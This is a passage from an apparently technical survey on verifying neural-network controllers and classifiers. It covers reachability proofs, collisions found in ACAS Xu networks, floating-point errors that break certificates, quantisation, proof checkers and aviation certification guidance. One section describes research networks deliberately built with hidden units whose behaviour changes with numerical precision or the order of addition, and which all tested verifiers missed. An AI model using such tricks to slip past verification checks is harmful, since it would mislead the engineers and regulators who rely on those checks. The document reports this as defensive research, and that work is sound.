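| 1 second | 4 to 7 | 1 to 2.5 | 5 to 6 |
| 2 seconds | 1.5 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 3.5 to 4 |
| 3 seconds | −0.5 to 6 | | 2.75 to 3 |

After three seconds, the intervals can no longer rule out a crash. But the vehicle never gets closer than 2 metres, because whenever the distance x is above 2, the next distance is x − 0.5(x − 2) = 0.5x + 1, which is also above 2.

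Checking only the sets at decision times can also miss a collision. Suppose a barrier stands across the road, between 7 and 7.5 metres from the wall. The vehicle's true range is 8 to 10 metres at the first decision and 5 to 6 metres at the second. Neither range contains the barrier, but the vehicle drives through it from every starting point. Step 3 of the procedure detects this collision by letting the elapsed time take any value from 0 to 1 second. The vehicle's distance during the first second then lies between 4 and 10 metres, which includes the barrier.

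A vehicle that turns or accelerates follows a curve, which many programs enclose with polynomial Taylor models. Some studies leave out the motion between decisions. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces this motion with a single straight jump per time step, so its proofs hold only at the ends of the jumps.

### Why the enclosures widen

The intervals widen here because of the dependency problem. The lower limit of 4 metres combines a starting position of 8 metres with a speed of 4, which the network chooses only at 10 metres. Each later step repeats this error on a range that is already too wide. Turning rotates the set, which adds the wrapping effect.

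More frequent decisions usually improve control, but they also give these errors more chances to accumulate. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this effect for an aircraft taxiing under camera control, with a second network generating the images. They divided the sideways positions and heading errors into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. With one decision per second, they could show that the aircraft would stay on the runway from 90% of the cells. That share fell to 76% with ten decisions per second and to zero with 100.

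The width of the cells explains much of this. There are 128 across at least 20 metres, so each is at least 15.6 cm wide. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft moves at most 5 cm in each step of a hundredth of a second, but if it starts near the edge of a cell, it can cross into the next one. The program then treats every position in the new cell as possible, including the far edge. The enclosure can therefore advance by a whole cell per step, which is more than 15 metres per second, or three times the aircraft's speed.

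ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided these steps by treating the controller as if it acted continuously. They replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error allowance, and got a safe result for 84% of the cells. But this result depends on the network's error staying within the allowance, which the verifiers could neither confirm nor refute for about 80% of the cells, although αβ-CROWN had up to 12 hours. In a few other cells the error was about 5% larger than the allowance.

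### Splitting, richer shapes and current limits

Splitting the starting range helps for a while. If the program treats 8 to 9 metres and 9 to 10 metres separately, the lower limits after three seconds are 1.125 and 1.25 metres, so it has ruled out a crash up to that point. After four seconds, both limits are below 0 again.

Keeping each state as a formula in the starting state is more effective. If x₀ is the starting distance, the distance after three seconds is 0.125x₀ + 1.75, which gives the exact range of 2.75 to 3 metres. Akinwande and colleagues carry linear bounds across time steps this way, and can also split the set of states partway through the motion. In two tests, splitting only the starting set into the same total number of pieces gave a final set 1.4 and 1.7 times as large in volume.

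Developers compare programs for such problems in a yearly competition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The table shows how long some of the proofs took. All three programs enclosed the motion between decisions.

| Task | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
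| Keeping a rotating body out of unsafe states | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Steering a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| The same task, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Docking a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

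CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved and rotated sets. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes, while JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was cut to a hundredth of its original width. In the robot task, the second controller was easier to verify because its developers had trained it on whole sets of states rather than single points.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The docking problem has only four, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time" while simulated flights look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is nonlinear in the state variables because it compares the spacecraft's total speed with its straight-line distance from the other spacecraft. Balancing a pole on a cart also involves four variables, but the controller makes 500 decisions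 in ten seconds. CORA proved that controller correct only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original width.

The programs proved or refuted essentially the same requirements in 2025 and 2026, though JuliaReach became faster and cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers have at most about a thousand units, and most of the starting sets are small. The quadrotor, for instance, starts within 0.4 metres of a given point, which is far less than its whole operating range, and must reach its target height within five seconds.

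### Working backward from a collision

Another approach starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states could lead to them. In the wall example, one backward step is enough. From any distance above 2 metres, the next distance is 0.5x + 1, which is also above 2. From 2 metres or less, the vehicle stands still. No position short of the wall leads to the wall, so the vehicle never reaches it, however long it runs. Programs can also combine forward and backward analysis, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does.

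Bak and Tran searched backward to test the 45 networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed and carries out each advisory immediately and exactly.
- The sensors are perfect.

Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range. They counted as colliding if they came within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation.

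The researchers first changed the system so that it rounds, or *quantises*, the state before running a network. They began with steps of 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. They divided all possible collisions along the same steps, which gave 1,267,200 sets of states, and treated each set as follows:

1. Compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate.
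2. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep only the states where a network would have ordered the turn that leads to the collision.
3. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, this collision cannot happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, it has found an unsafe encounter.
4. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, halve the rounding steps and search again.

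The search doesn't need to bound the network's output, because it runs the network once for each rounded state. The backward sets are exact for the rounded system, so the search also avoids the widening that occurs with forward enclosures.

#### The unsafe encounters

Within a minute, the search found collisions that also occurred without rounding. In one, the drone flew at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get away. The aircraft were 309 ft apart 58 seconds after the start. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

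A second encounter is more troubling because the networks caused the collision. The intruder approached from behind at 1,100 ft/s, while the drone flew at 114 ft/s and was already moving away from the intruder's path. If both had flown straight on from their recorded starting positions, they would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart. Instead, the networks turned the drone back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 ft of each other.

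In a third case, the intruder flew at only 390 ft/s, and the aircraft collided after more than two and a half minutes. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. A continuous network can therefore change its behaviour abruptly if its inputs jump.

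Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With finer rounding, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they again found a collision in the original system.

The search looked for collisions only once a second. This doesn't affect the collisions it found, but it weakens the proof of safety. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 ft/s each cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they can pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that the analysis could cover continuous time if the sets were enlarged. Every moment is within half a second of a check, and at a closing speed of 2,400 ft/s the separation changes by at most 1,200 ft in that time. A proof that the aircraft are more than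 1,700 ft apart at every check would therefore also rule out collisions between checks.

Random simulation finds few of these collisions. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. When the vertical separation was changing, the rate was about one in 21 million. The backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 882 ft/s, but 150 million equal-altitude simulations produced none in which it flew faster than 452 ft/s.

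### Why proofs about single decisions missed the collisions

By then, researchers had been verifying these networks for years, mostly against ten properties. Those properties still make up the ACAS Xu benchmark in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. One requires the network to output a turn advisory if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Each property constrains the network's output for one set of inputs and doesn't describe where the aircraft go next.

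Aircraft can still collide when a network satisfies a rule of this kind. In the first encounter, the network ordered a turn at the earliest opportunity, but no turn was quick enough. In the second, it ordered 47 weak right turns in a row, each of only 1.5 degrees, which changed the drone's heading by 70.5 degrees in total. A property of one decision can rule out such collisions only if it accounts for what later decisions can still achieve.

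Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) formulated such a property for VerticalCAS (VCAS), the simplified system for climbs and descents, in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They call an advisory "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it until the next decision, a stronger or reversed advisory can still prevent a collision. If the system starts in a safeable situation and always chooses a safeable advisory when one exists, each decision leaves a safe option for the next. By induction, no collision occurs under the assumed motion.

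The networks failed this test. Julian and colleagues ran 42,032 queries on the solver Reluplex, which took 11 hours and found 3,957 counterexamples. In most of these, the network's output was "clear of conflict". Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because the researchers had enlarged the unsafe regions to give them the straight edges that Reluplex requires.

### Proofs for simpler collision-avoidance systems

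*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved safety over whole encounters for two simpler systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, under stated limits on the aircraft's motion and the pilot's response. Bak and Tran report that the HorizontalCAS proof fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s and still took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, their backward search proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, but the same networks caused collisions at other speeds.

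The proofs also depend on accurate sensors and prompt pilot responses. With sensor error included, the 2019 analysis could not verify HorizontalCAS. In many cells the system could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not exclude the possibility that it would keep reversing its advice until the aircraft collided.

Delay creates a similar problem for VerticalCAS. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) found that safety was no longer guaranteed if the pilot could take three seconds to respond. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is climbing slightly below the intruder, and the system advises a descent. If the pilot reacts late, the aircraft may climb past the intruder, and the system will then advise a climb. By then the pilot may be following the earlier advice to descend.

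### Controllers trained to contract

A developer can also train the controller so that differences between trajectories shrink towards zero, instead of following a set of possible states step by step. A system is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed exponential rate. The vehicle in the wall example is contracting beyond 2 metres, because the gap between two possible positions halves every second. A proof of contraction bounds the gap while the trajectories stay in the region where the proof holds, so the bound does not loosen with every decision.

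Harapanahalli and colleagues trained their quadrotor controller in this way, together with a second network that defines how to measure the distance between two states. By that measure, the distance between two trajectories shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−0.1t) after t seconds, so it at least halves about every seven seconds. The limits they set on the measure allow the ordinary distance to grow at first, to about seven times its starting value, and it is certain to be smaller than at the start only after about 20 seconds.

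The condition for contraction concerns a 10-by-10 matrix whose entries depend on the state. The researchers split the region into 100 boxes and used CROWN to bound every entry on each box. Checking every combination of lowest and highest entries would have meant testing 2¹⁰⁰ matrices per box, but a theorem about interval matrices reduced this to 1,024. Along each axis, the certified region extends 10 metres either way and includes speeds of up to 5 metres per second. It is far larger than the starting set of the competition's quadrotor, although the two tasks and models differ.

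The guarantee applies to a planned flight path if a wide enough tube around the path lies inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues have not proved that every flight that starts in the region stays there, and some simulated flights left it and then returned. They also leave limits on the control inputs to future research, although real motors cannot deliver unlimited changes in thrust. Their proof assumes that the controller acts continuously.

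### Motion, disturbances, timing and other aircraft

Every proof about behaviour over time depends on a *motion model*, the equations that describe how the vehicle responds to a command. In Bak and Tran's model, the drone turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second from the moment of the advisory. A real aircraft has to roll into a turn first, and a proof must either model that roll or allow for it as a disturbance.

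The verification result can depend on the size of the permitted disturbance. Suppose a steady wind pushes the vehicle in the wall example forward at 0.2 metres per second. Once the vehicle is within 2 metres of the wall, the network sets its speed to zero but never makes it reverse, so the wind keeps pushing it forward. From any start between 8 and 10 metres, the vehicle hits the wall within 15 seconds. The proof that it never reaches the wall is correct only when there is no wind.

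The timing of decisions matters in the same way. Without wind, the vehicle is safe if no command lasts more than two seconds, because it covers at most x − 2 metres in that time. If it starts at 10 metres and the next decision comes three seconds later, it hits the wall after 2.5 seconds. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, three programs proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range of angles within half a second if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth program, immrax, treated the same controller as acting continuously and found a case in which the pendulum reaches the range too late. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real systems neither update at exactly regular intervals nor act perfectly continuously, and they leave variable timing to future research.

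Verification also has to assume limits on how people respond. In one VerticalCAS test, the aircraft starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 ft/s and must stay more than 100 ft above or below the intruder for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved this for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a violation when the pilot always chooses the worst one. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so the violation is not yet a collision.

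The other aircraft's behaviour is the hardest assumption to justify, since the developer doesn't control it. Bak and Tran observe that no such system can guarantee safety against an intruder that is faster and manoeuvres to cause a collision. A proof must therefore restrict how the intruder can fly, and assuming straight flight at constant speed is very restrictive. If an intruder flying at 1,000 ft/s changes course by one degree, after a minute it is more than 1,000 ft from its predicted position, which is twice the separation that counts as a collision.

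## From the verified model to the installed system

Most of the bounds described so far apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the program installed in an aircraft rounds nearly every result. It may also add numbers in a different order, store the weights in fewer bits, or run on a different chip from the one its developers used. Each of these differences can change the output, usually very slightly but sometimes by a lot. The verifier can also contain errors, and its proof covers only the weights it analysed.

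### How the order of addition changes a result

Computers usually store real numbers in *floating-point* form, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so a program that adds 1 to 100,000,000 gets 100,000,000 again.

Suppose a unit in a network adds the terms 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. The exact sum is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0, because the first step rounds away the 1. If the program adds the two large terms first, they cancel and the result is 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. If safety requires an output of at least 0.5, the network meets the requirement in exact arithmetic but may fail it in the installed program.

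Developers often don't control the order of additions. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel units, and the order in which it combines the partial sums can vary between runs. *TAO* (2025) also lists merging several operations into one as a source of such variation.

The installed program may even compute a different function from the verified model. Verifiers usually read an exported copy of the trained network, and George and colleagues point out that conversion can change what the network computes. For example, the copy may treat the edges of an image differently, or add a list of numbers along the columns of a table instead of the rows. A proof about the copy can be correct and still not apply to the network that the developer trained or installed.

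### Certified networks that fail when they run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors alone can invalidate a certificate. They adjusted the brightness of images until an exact verifier could only just certify the network's answer, then searched the certified neighbourhood for an image that the running program classified differently. They found such images for each of five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, using a separate search for each because the rounding errors differed.

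Those certificates had almost no margin. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether the problem also affects ordinary certificates. The certifier subtracts each other class's score from the chosen class's score, and certifies the image if every difference exceeds L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant for that difference and ε is the largest permitted distance from the image. It calculates in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it.

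Murray found false certificates on three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only for ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared for ε between 0.0004 and 0.009. A search around the certified test images found none at the values of ε that researchers normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then altered the weights of the handwritten-digit classifier to make its rounding errors about a million times larger, while hardly changing the exact function. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, the search found a permitted image that the program classified differently. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. More of the certificates may be wrong, because the search can miss violations.

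Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the exact output, and *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the installed program can produce. They gave a digit classifier extra hidden units that respond to numerical precision or the order of addition and change the network's answers in some environments.

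One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier set-ups, including versions of DeepPoly and β-CROWN, on these networks. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in the precision test and in the hardest of three tests based on the order of addition, and all ten detected it in the easiest of those three. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the behaviour in the hardest network, although a permissible order of addition would.

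These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one like them. For a developer who controls training, Murray's results suggest that rounding matters mainly when the margin is tiny or the arithmetic uses few bits. But that is a judgement about likely rounding errors, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the ordinary digit classifier from the altered one.

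### Rounding outward

A verifier can keep its own rounding from making its bounds too narrow by *rounding outward*. After every operation, it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up to the next number it can store. In the three-term sum, 100,000,000 + 1 lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 leaves a range of 0 to 8, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the program's answer, 0.

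The order of addition still matters. If the verifier adds the two large terms first, no step needs rounding, and both limits are 1. These limits are correct for exact arithmetic but exclude the 0 that a program gets by adding from left to right. Szász and colleagues proved in general that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always encloses the exact value, but is certain to enclose the program's value only if it follows the program's order of operations and precision.

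Outward rounding is also slow in today's tools. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that PyRAT offers it only on CPUs and lets users switch it off for speed. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested several verifiers on nine of the competition networks built from 3-SAT problems. They switched off the preliminary searches for violations and allowed five minutes per network.

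With outward rounding, PyRAT decided only one of the nine. On a graphics processor, without outward rounding, it reported two false properties as proved. αβ-CROWN also gave two false proofs on an ordinary processor, and repeated one of them on a graphics processor. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outward on both kinds of processor. It made no mistakes but decided only two networks.

This test is unusually severe. αβ-CROWN decided all 100 networks of this kind correctly in the competition, where it used its full set of methods. In the 3-SAT construction, an input that satisfies every clause also makes the output exactly equal to the limit, so a tiny rounding error can change the answer. Such an error is much less likely to change the answer for a controller with a comfortable margin.

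### Adding an allowance for rounding

Another remedy is to calculate how far the installed program's output can be from the exact one. If the difference is at most δ for every input in a box, the engineer subtracts δ from the certified lower bound and adds it to the upper bound.

The standard calculation starts from the *unit roundoff* u, the largest relative error of a single rounded operation. It is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in 32-bit arithmetic. In a sum of n products, each product passes through at most n roundings, one when the program multiplies and up to n − 1 when it adds. This is true for every order of addition. The total error is therefore at most about

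n · u · (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

For 100 products of size at most 1, the allowance is about 0.0006. In the usual 16-bit format, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the allowance is about 5, which would make most bounds useless. For the three-term sum in 32-bit arithmetic, which needs only two additions, the allowance is about 24. This is much larger than the real error of 1, but it correctly indicates that the result is unreliable.

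In a deeper network, the errors pass through each layer as the radius does in IBP. The program multiplies them by the absolute values of the weights and adds the layer's own rounding error. ReLU doesn't enlarge the errors or add new ones.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of addition with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard. The allowance avoids that search by covering all orders at once, but it assumes that the program adds up these particular products. Some fast methods for image networks, such as Winograd convolution, combine the inputs before multiplying. Jia and Rinard note that Winograd convolution has larger numerical errors, so it needs its own analysis.

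Murray added an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz check. A program that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray kept the constant L of the exact network and required each difference in scores to exceed L·ε plus the allowance, which holds throughout the neighbourhood. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. It only slightly reduced the share of images both certified and correctly classified, except on the colour photographs, where measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most of the loss.

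Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate, unverified Python program. The proof assumes that the installed program rounds every operation to the nearest number its numeric format can represent, and that it uses activation functions that need no rounding, which include ReLU but not tanh. The certifier checks separately that no number becomes too large for the format.

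### Quantised networks and identical runs

*Quantisation* stores weights in coarser steps, often as 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. It can change the function the network computes. The spike network contains the constants 0.501, 0.505 and 0.509. Rounding them to two decimals gives 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51, and the three ReLU terms no longer cancel. The output is then −4 for every x above 0.51, outside the original network's certified bounds of −1 and 1. The developer therefore has to verify the quantised network.

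Quantisation can also make the arithmetic easier to verify. Integer addition is exact in any order as long as the total fits into the space reserved for it, which interval bounds can prove. For example, the sum of 100 products of 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most about 1.6 million, while a 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. The network must still round when it converts these totals back to 8 bits. If the steps have size s, rounding to the nearest step changes a value by at most s/2, so a verifier can enclose the operation between two parallel lines. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks for avoiding floating-point problems, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a promising alternative.

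In *bit-exact deployment*, the developer fixes the precision, rounding and order of every operation, so the same input always gives the same output. A verifier that follows this sequence and rounds outward is practically sound. *TAO* reports that tools such as FPRev can recover the order of addition from a running system. Exact repetition across different graphics processors is possible, but it slows computation and takes engineering effort. Repetition is easier on a small controller with a single processor core, which typically adds in a fixed order.

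Exhaustive tests, such as running a collision-avoidance network at every grid point, also depend on how the installed system rounds numbers. If engineers run the tests with the installed program and hardware, the results already include this rounding. But the tests remain a proof only if the program repeats those results exactly in flight.

### Looking for errors in the verifier

A verifier with perfect arithmetic can still contain a programming mistake. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed the kind of test with planted violations that the 2025 competition later used. They trained small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and the right answer at nearby inputs where a search would look. They kept a planted violation only if several strong searches failed to find it, which left 206 in 26 networks. They also included properties without planted violations,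 so developers could not assume every property was false.

The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. On one network, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported all nine false properties as proved when they split on the states of hidden units. Both computed bounds with the same library, which treated layers that average small patches of an image as if neighbouring patches never overlapped, but in this network they did. The library's developers have since corrected the mistake. A 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on three other networks, and the cause remains unknown.

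Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence when they share a library. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different teams, but they share a library and gave the same wrong answers for the same reason. Passing the benchmark is also limited evidence of soundness, because the benchmark can reveal mistakes only in the kinds of layers and properties it contains.

### Certificates that a small program can check

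Finding a proof can take hours and hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but checking one can be simple. A *proof certificate* records where the verifier split the problem, which slopes α it chose for the lower lines, and which multipliers β it used for the conditions. A small checker then repeats only the final calculation.

For the two-ReLU network, the certificate for the earlier proof that f(x) ≤ 0.5 only has to record the split on the second unit and the value β = 1/2 for both cases. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the range and that β is not negative, then recalculates the two bounds. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found β. A bad choice of β would give a bound too loose to prove the requirement, and the checker would reject the certificate.

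Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing tool of this kind works with a particular verifier and cannot check most others. The checker can also contain mistakes. TorchLean partly addresses both problems by defining networks and checking certificates inside Lean. Lean checks every proof with its *kernel*, a small core program that accepts only valid steps of reasoning.

TorchLean represents a network as a graph of basic operations. It interprets this graph in exact arithmetic to prove theorems, with intervals or linear bounds to verify the network, and with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic to execute it. George and colleagues proved that the 32-bit model agrees with the mathematical rule "calculate exactly, then round", provided that no number overflows or becomes undefined. TorchLean checks a certificate from an outside verifier such as αβ-CROWN by recomputing the bounds on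 the same graph.

The results so far are modest. On 30 problems with a digit classifier, TorchLean's own linear bounds proved six properties and its intervals proved none. An outside program proved 13, but those count as checked only after TorchLean has replayed them. George and colleagues describe the checked results as verified by Lean, but the calculation used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which the kernel cannot reason about, so the six results also depend on that arithmetic. The bit-by-bit model avoids this dependence but is extremely slow. One step in training a controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

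The *trusted base* of a safety claim is everything that has to be correct for the claim to hold. The remedies remove different parts of it.

| Remedy | What the engineer no longer has to trust | What still has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding | The verifier's own rounding | The verifier's code, and the match with the program's order and precision |
| Allowance for rounding | The order of addition | The calculation of the allowance, and the program's precision and method of calculation |
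| Verifying the quantised network | That storing weights in fewer bits does no harm | The integer code and the conversion of inputs |
| Bit-exact deployment | That different runs and machines agree | The recorded sequence of operations |
| Hidden counterexamples | Nothing completely, although they expose some mistakes | The whole verifier |
| Proof certificate | The search for the proof | The checker, the network file and the written requirement |
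| TorchLean | The informal argument that a bounding method is sound, where Lean has a proof | Lean's kernel, the formal definitions, code for graphics processors and the hardware |

For a small controller, an engineer could combine a certificate for the quantised network with a bit-exact program, and would then have to take little about the verifier or the arithmetic on trust. Someone would still have to show that the installed file is the one the checker read.

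### When the weights change

A bound is calculated from particular weights. If a developer retrains the network, the old proof remains correct for the old weights but does not apply to the new network, even if the new network does better in tests. For example, the two-ReLU network meets the requirement f(x) ≥ −0.1 for every x from 0 to 1. If retraining changes the weight on its second unit from −1 to −1.3, the output at x = 1 becomes 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, which violates the requirement.

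Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, avoid verifying each new network from the beginning by calculating in advance which weight changes are harmless. They set a lower and an upper limit for every weight and use IBP to bound the output of all networks within those limits. If the weight in the example stays between −1.1 and −0.9, the output at x = 1 stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If retraining produces a weight of −1.3, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value, −1.1. The guarantee holds regardless of the data or training method used.

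The program searches for the largest box of weights that keeps performance above a chosen level. Calculating a bound once takes at most four times as long as an ordinary run of the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the largest box is not always the most useful, because it may mainly allow changes to weights that hardly matter. The boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early, so the program saves several during the search. After repeated updates, the weights must stay inside the boxes for all earlier tasks.

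Their guarantee is weaker than a certified bound on an operating range because it concerns average performance, such as accuracy on an earlier task, which they estimate from a finite sample. With 10,000 held-out examples, a claim at 95% confidence needs an allowance of about 1.2 percentage points for sampling error. To guarantee 90% accuracy, they must therefore prove that every network in the box is at least 91.2% accurate on the sample. Even then, an update could make the network fail on an input it used to get right.

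In principle, a verifier could bound the output over both a box of inputs and a box of weights, and the range certificate would then hold after any update that stayed inside the box of weights. But intervals for the weights widen the bounds further than intervals for the inputs alone. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found loose bounds even with fixed inputs. In deep networks, small changes in the early layers widen the final bounds so much that their method may leave those layers almost no room to change. In their experiment with colour photographs, they retrained only the last layer after the first task.

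## What regulators accept as evidence

A certified bound helps a manufacturer win approval only if the regulator accepts it as evidence. Aviation rules mostly state the result a manufacturer must achieve. Regulators recognise *means of compliance*, which are methods they accept for showing that result. A manufacturer can propose another method but must justify it. An industry standard has covered mathematical proofs about conventional airborne software since 2011. For neural networks, regulators and industry have so far produced only guidance, proposals and draft standards.

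### Proof in place of tests

Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept as a means of compliance. Its objectives include showing that the code meets its requirements, which developers mostly do through reviews and tests. DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), sets out how the objectives change when a developer uses *formal methods*, meaning mathematical analysis of the software. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explains that the results of such an analysis can replace some of the test results a developer would otherwise submit.

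DO-178C states that testing cannot, in general, show the absence of errors. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, quotes this passage and DO-333's main condition in *Relation to safety standards*. Under that condition, a method counts as formal analysis only if it is sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". Interval and linear bounds can meet this condition. SobolBox, a competition tool, cannot meet it however carefully it searches, because it infers its answers from test points.

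The developer must also justify the assumptions behind the analysis, such as the range of the input data or how the processor rounds. The mathematical model of the software must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real program can do, so a model that uses exact arithmetic must allow for rounding.

Developers who rely on a tool's results without checking them have to *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. Qualifying a large verifier would take a lot of work, but a small program that checks proof certificates should be much easier to qualify.

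Even a developer who uses formal methods as widely as possible must still do some testing. A proof about code assumes that the processor executes the code as the model describes, and developers need tests on the actual hardware to check this. NASA expected developers to need more guidance than DO-333 provides, so in 2012 it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. The study produced the worked examples in NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

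These standards fit neural networks badly. DO-178C expects developers to trace each part of the code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests execute. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) points out that no single weight or line of a network's code represents a design choice that could be traced to a requirement. Tests can also cover the code too easily, since one run of a simple network can execute nearly every line. DO-333 could support a proof that the installed program correctly implements the trained network, but it was not written to show that training produced the right network.

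### EASA's objectives for trained networks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this gap in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but the agency may apply parts of it to individual certification projects. The paper lists objectives for the *applicant* (the company seeking approval) and suggests means of compliance for many of them.

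The applicant first defines the parameters of the ODD and their ranges. EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on another, which would let the landing aid's ODD exclude great heights directly above the runway. Experts then review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete.

#### Whether the data cover the ODD

EASA suggests checking the completeness of the data by dividing the input space into *hypercubes*, which are boxes with one dimension for each operating parameter, and counting the data points in each. The applicant chooses how finely to divide each parameter. The counts measure only the data, not the network's behavior between data points. If the spike network's range were divided into 100 equal pieces, each piece would contain at least one of the 101 test points, but the test would still miss the spike.

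EASA also suggests projecting the data onto two or three dimensions and looking for empty areas. A gap in five-dimensional data can disappear in the projection, because points in front of or behind it fill the same area.

When a network serves as a surrogate, EASA allows all the data, including the test data, to come from a high-fidelity model. That model's error needs separate evidence.

#### Generalisation bounds are statistical

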